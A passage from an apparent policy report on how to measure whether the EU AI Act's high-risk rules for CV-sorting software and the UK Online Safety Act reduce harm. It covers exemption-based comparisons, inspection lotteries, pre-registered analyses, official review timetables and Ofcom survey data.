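| Dates | Test the same products every month and look for a change when each has to comply | Suppliers may comply early, or something else may happen at the same time |

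An exemption makes the first comparison possible. A CV sorter on the market before 2 December 2027 does not have to meet the high-risk rules unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but a private company's old CV sorter could stay exempt indefinitely.

The same exemption could hide an effect if researchers pool all products. Suppose the rules cover 30% of the market in the first year and reduce wrongful rejections there by 20%. Wrongful rejections across the whole market would fall by only 6%, and a before-and-after study would need about 4,200 events to detect that, instead of the 350 needed to detect a 20% fall. Researchers should test covered and exempt products separately. They should also measure how much new products were already improving on old ones before 2027, and subtract that from any later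 gap.

Enforcement will create further dates to study. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office must publish its decisions on finished AI systems that break the rules, including the companies' names. Researchers could test a named company's product before and after the decision and compare it with rivals' products unaffected by the decision.

A lottery for inspections would give stronger evidence than any of these comparisons. National authorities will not have enough staff to inspect every supplier at once, so they could choose at random which to inspect first. At the start, the suppliers inspected early would differ from those still waiting only by chance. This would measure the effect of inspections, not of the whole law, because all the suppliers would be under the same legal duties. MacLennan and Little concluded that randomised trials, combined with difference-in-differences, were feasible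 for specific online safety measures, but warned that a trial could leave a control group of children more exposed to harm. A lottery for inspections would avoid most of that problem if the authority still responded to urgent complaints.

### Publishing the plan and testing other explanations

Before anyone sees the results from after December 2027, the researchers should publish their main measure, their comparison, the size of effect they expect to detect and the products they will leave out. Otherwise they could try 20 reasonable analyses and report the one that shows an improvement. If the law had no effect and the 20 tests were independent, there would be about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one result that was significant at the 5% level.

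In the plan, researchers should also set out what results they would expect if something other than the law had caused the change. If products improved because newer AI models are less biased, exempt products that use the same models should improve too. If suppliers have learned to recognise test CVs, their products should do better on old pairs than on newly written ones. Researchers can also run the same analysis as if the rules had begun in June 2027. If they find an equally large "effect" with that false start date, they should distrust the method.

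Avoidance is harder to rule out. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) argues that companies rearrange their decisions to stay below legal thresholds, and that risks move to places where regulators see less. Its data come from research on why engineering students drop out, so for AI this is only a hypothesis, though a plausible one. For example, an employer might stop using its CV sorter and let recruiters paste applications into an ordinary chatbot. The remaining CV sorters could then pass every test while applicants were no better off. The smaller sample of real job applications is meant to detect this.

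### The EU's official reviews

The AI Act has its own timetable of reviews, set out in the European Commission's *Article 112*.

| Due | What the Commission must review |
|---|---|
| Every year | Whether to change the bans or the list of high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Office's powers and resources |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Whether to add high-risk areas, change the transparency rules or improve supervision |
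| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The Act as a whole, including how enforcement is organised |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement in the Act's first years |

The Act lists four things that deserve special attention in the four-yearly reports that begin in 2028: the resources of national authorities, the fines they have imposed, the technical standards available, and the number of companies entering the market. These indicators could show that nobody is enforcing the law, but none of them measures harm.

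The Omnibus made the timing worse by delaying the high-risk rules without moving the review dates. The August 2028 report would have come two years after the rules for hiring software began, but it will now come only eight months after. Even the general review of 2029 will cover only 20 months of experience, and many employers may still be using software that the rules don't cover, because older products are exempt.

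The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first yearly review, shows the kind of evidence the Commission can use at present. Officials consulted member states, considered 547 responses to a public consultation and sorted 3,791 incidents from the OECD's monitor, covering January 2024 to May 2025. They judged that almost half were outside the Act's scope or already covered by other EU law. They found that about 30% deserved closer study, and that a third of those probably belonged to the high-risk areas.

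That leaves roughly 380 incidents in 17 months across all eight listed areas worldwide. In theory, 380 events are just enough to detect a 20% fall. But if a tenth of them concerned hiring, there would be 38, too few to detect even a 50% fall. The Commission also acknowledges that the database is incomplete and not fully verified. Its short descriptions of incidents were often too vague to classify, so the report mostly uses expressions such as "substantial part" instead of exact proportions.

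The Commission was looking for gaps in the law, and incident reports are quite good for that. The review identified sexual deepfakes as a problem that the existing bans did not cover. But the Commission also wrote that it expected the rules to mitigate certain incidents once they applied, and an evaluation would have to test that expectation. The Commission plans to coordinate monitoring with national authorities before the next yearly review. Article 112 does not prevent it from adding a baseline of test applications to that work. Without such a baseline or something similar, the planned reviews are unlikely to detect an effect on harm.

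### Britain's evaluation programmes

Section 178 of the Online Safety Act is more direct, requiring the Secretary of State to review how effective the Act is at making services use systems that minimise the risk of harm. The review must take place between two and five years after the last of the main duties on services begins, which gives officials time to gather evidence.

The government also started planning its evaluation early. It hired a consultancy to design an evaluation framework in 2023, while the Online Safety Act was still a bill, as described in PUBLIC's *Developing a monitoring and evaluation framework for the Online Safety Bill* (2023). The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Online Safety Act 2023* called the government's monitoring and evaluation plan good.

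The work since then has been less impressive. As technology secretary, Kendall (2025) promised the Commons science committee "a comprehensive programme" with Ofcom and the Home Office. But when a researcher asked for the minutes of the evaluation's official steering group, the department replied that the group had been "short-lived" and that the department held no minutes. According to *FOIA request about the DSIT/Ofcom Online Safety Monitoring & Evaluation Steering Group* (privacyx, 2026), the government had still not published its approach to evaluation. It had meanwhile announced new limits on children's access to social media, and its initial response to the consultation on them did not mention formally evaluating the existing Act.

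Ofcom has better data, because it surveyed children before the new duties to protect them began in July 2025. Its *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) compares answers from March and April 2025 with answers from November and December.

| What children reported | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Having to prove their age (aged 8–17, with profiles on popular services) | 41% | 51% |
| Seeing upsetting and inappropriate content in the past four weeks (aged 11–17) | 29% | 24% |
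| Seeing at least one item from a list of harmful content in the past four weeks (aged 11–17) | 70% | 73% |

The first row measures what companies did, which changed in the expected direction. The other two measure exposure to harm but give different results. Ofcom suggests the fall from 29% to 24% may mean there is less of the worst content, and treats the change from 70% to 73% as no real difference. Both interpretations are reasonable, but an evaluator who chose the measure after seeing the results could report either success or failure.

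The survey also has no comparison group, so it cannot show what children would have seen without the Act. The results for individual services partly make up for this. Children's reports of the most harmful types of content fell from 32% to 25% for YouTube and from 30% to 23% for Facebook, but rose from 35% to 42% for TikTok. If Ofcom published when each service introduced each safety measure, researchers could check whether exposure fell soon afterwards on that service and not on the others.

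Overlapping laws also make it harder to attribute an effect to one law. 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026) reviews changes at 70 platforms that operate under the Online Safety Act, Britain's children's code and the EU's Digital Services Act. An evaluator can learn little about any one of these laws from a privacy setting that all three encourage.

Much of the other British evidence is about behaviour. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* counts more than 69 million age checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. Ofcom describes the report as early findings, not a final verdict on whether the checks work. Ofcom's *Online Safety Business Survey* (2026) asked staff at 125 services how they were responding to the Act. Such figures cover only the first steps between legislation and a reduction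 in harm.

Kendall promised to publish post-implementation reviews of the cyber bill and to monitor the number and cost of attacks. National totals would be a poor test, because better AI and the bill's reporting duty could both raise them even if the law works. Evaluators could learn more by comparing organisations just inside the law's scope with similar ones just outside it, giving both groups the same survey.

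Of these official programmes, the one for the Online Safety Act has the best chance of finding an effect, because it has a baseline and the law requires it to assess effectiveness. It could plausibly detect the effect of a particular measure on a particular service, but it is much less likely to produce a credible figure for the Act as a whole. It covers AI only where people encounter it on regulated services, so it excludes, for example, job applicants in Britain who are rejected by AI hiring tools.

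### What data would help?

The EU's equality bodies, which enforce the law against discrimination, may be best placed to run an evaluation for hiring software. If they need documents that companies keep under the AI Act for their work, the Omnibus lets them obtain these through the national authority. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX* explains that authorities must also send them reports of serious incidents that involve breaches of fundamental rights. But most of the companies' documents will not exist until the high-risk rules apply, so they cannot provide a baseline.

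Outside researchers would need permission to test the software and a dated list of the versions each supplier has released in each country. Suppliers could provide the list with little effort, and it would show whether they complied early and whether they released the same version worldwide. Researchers would also need to know how many people each version screens, so that they could convert changes in percentages into numbers. For example, if a CV sorter handles 2 million applications a year from ethnic minority applicants, and wrongful rejections fall from 3% to 2.4%, there are 12,000 fewer wrongful rejections a year.

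A power in Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act could serve as a model. It lets ministers create a scheme that gives independent researchers access to online safety data, which Kendall said would help them study whether companies' safety processes work. The power does not cover hiring software.

In the EU, the AI Office can order companies to give it access to the AI systems it supervises, and it can appoint outside experts and auditors to help. It could therefore commission matched test applications for any of those systems that are hiring products. A national authority would decide whether to do the same for other CV sorters.
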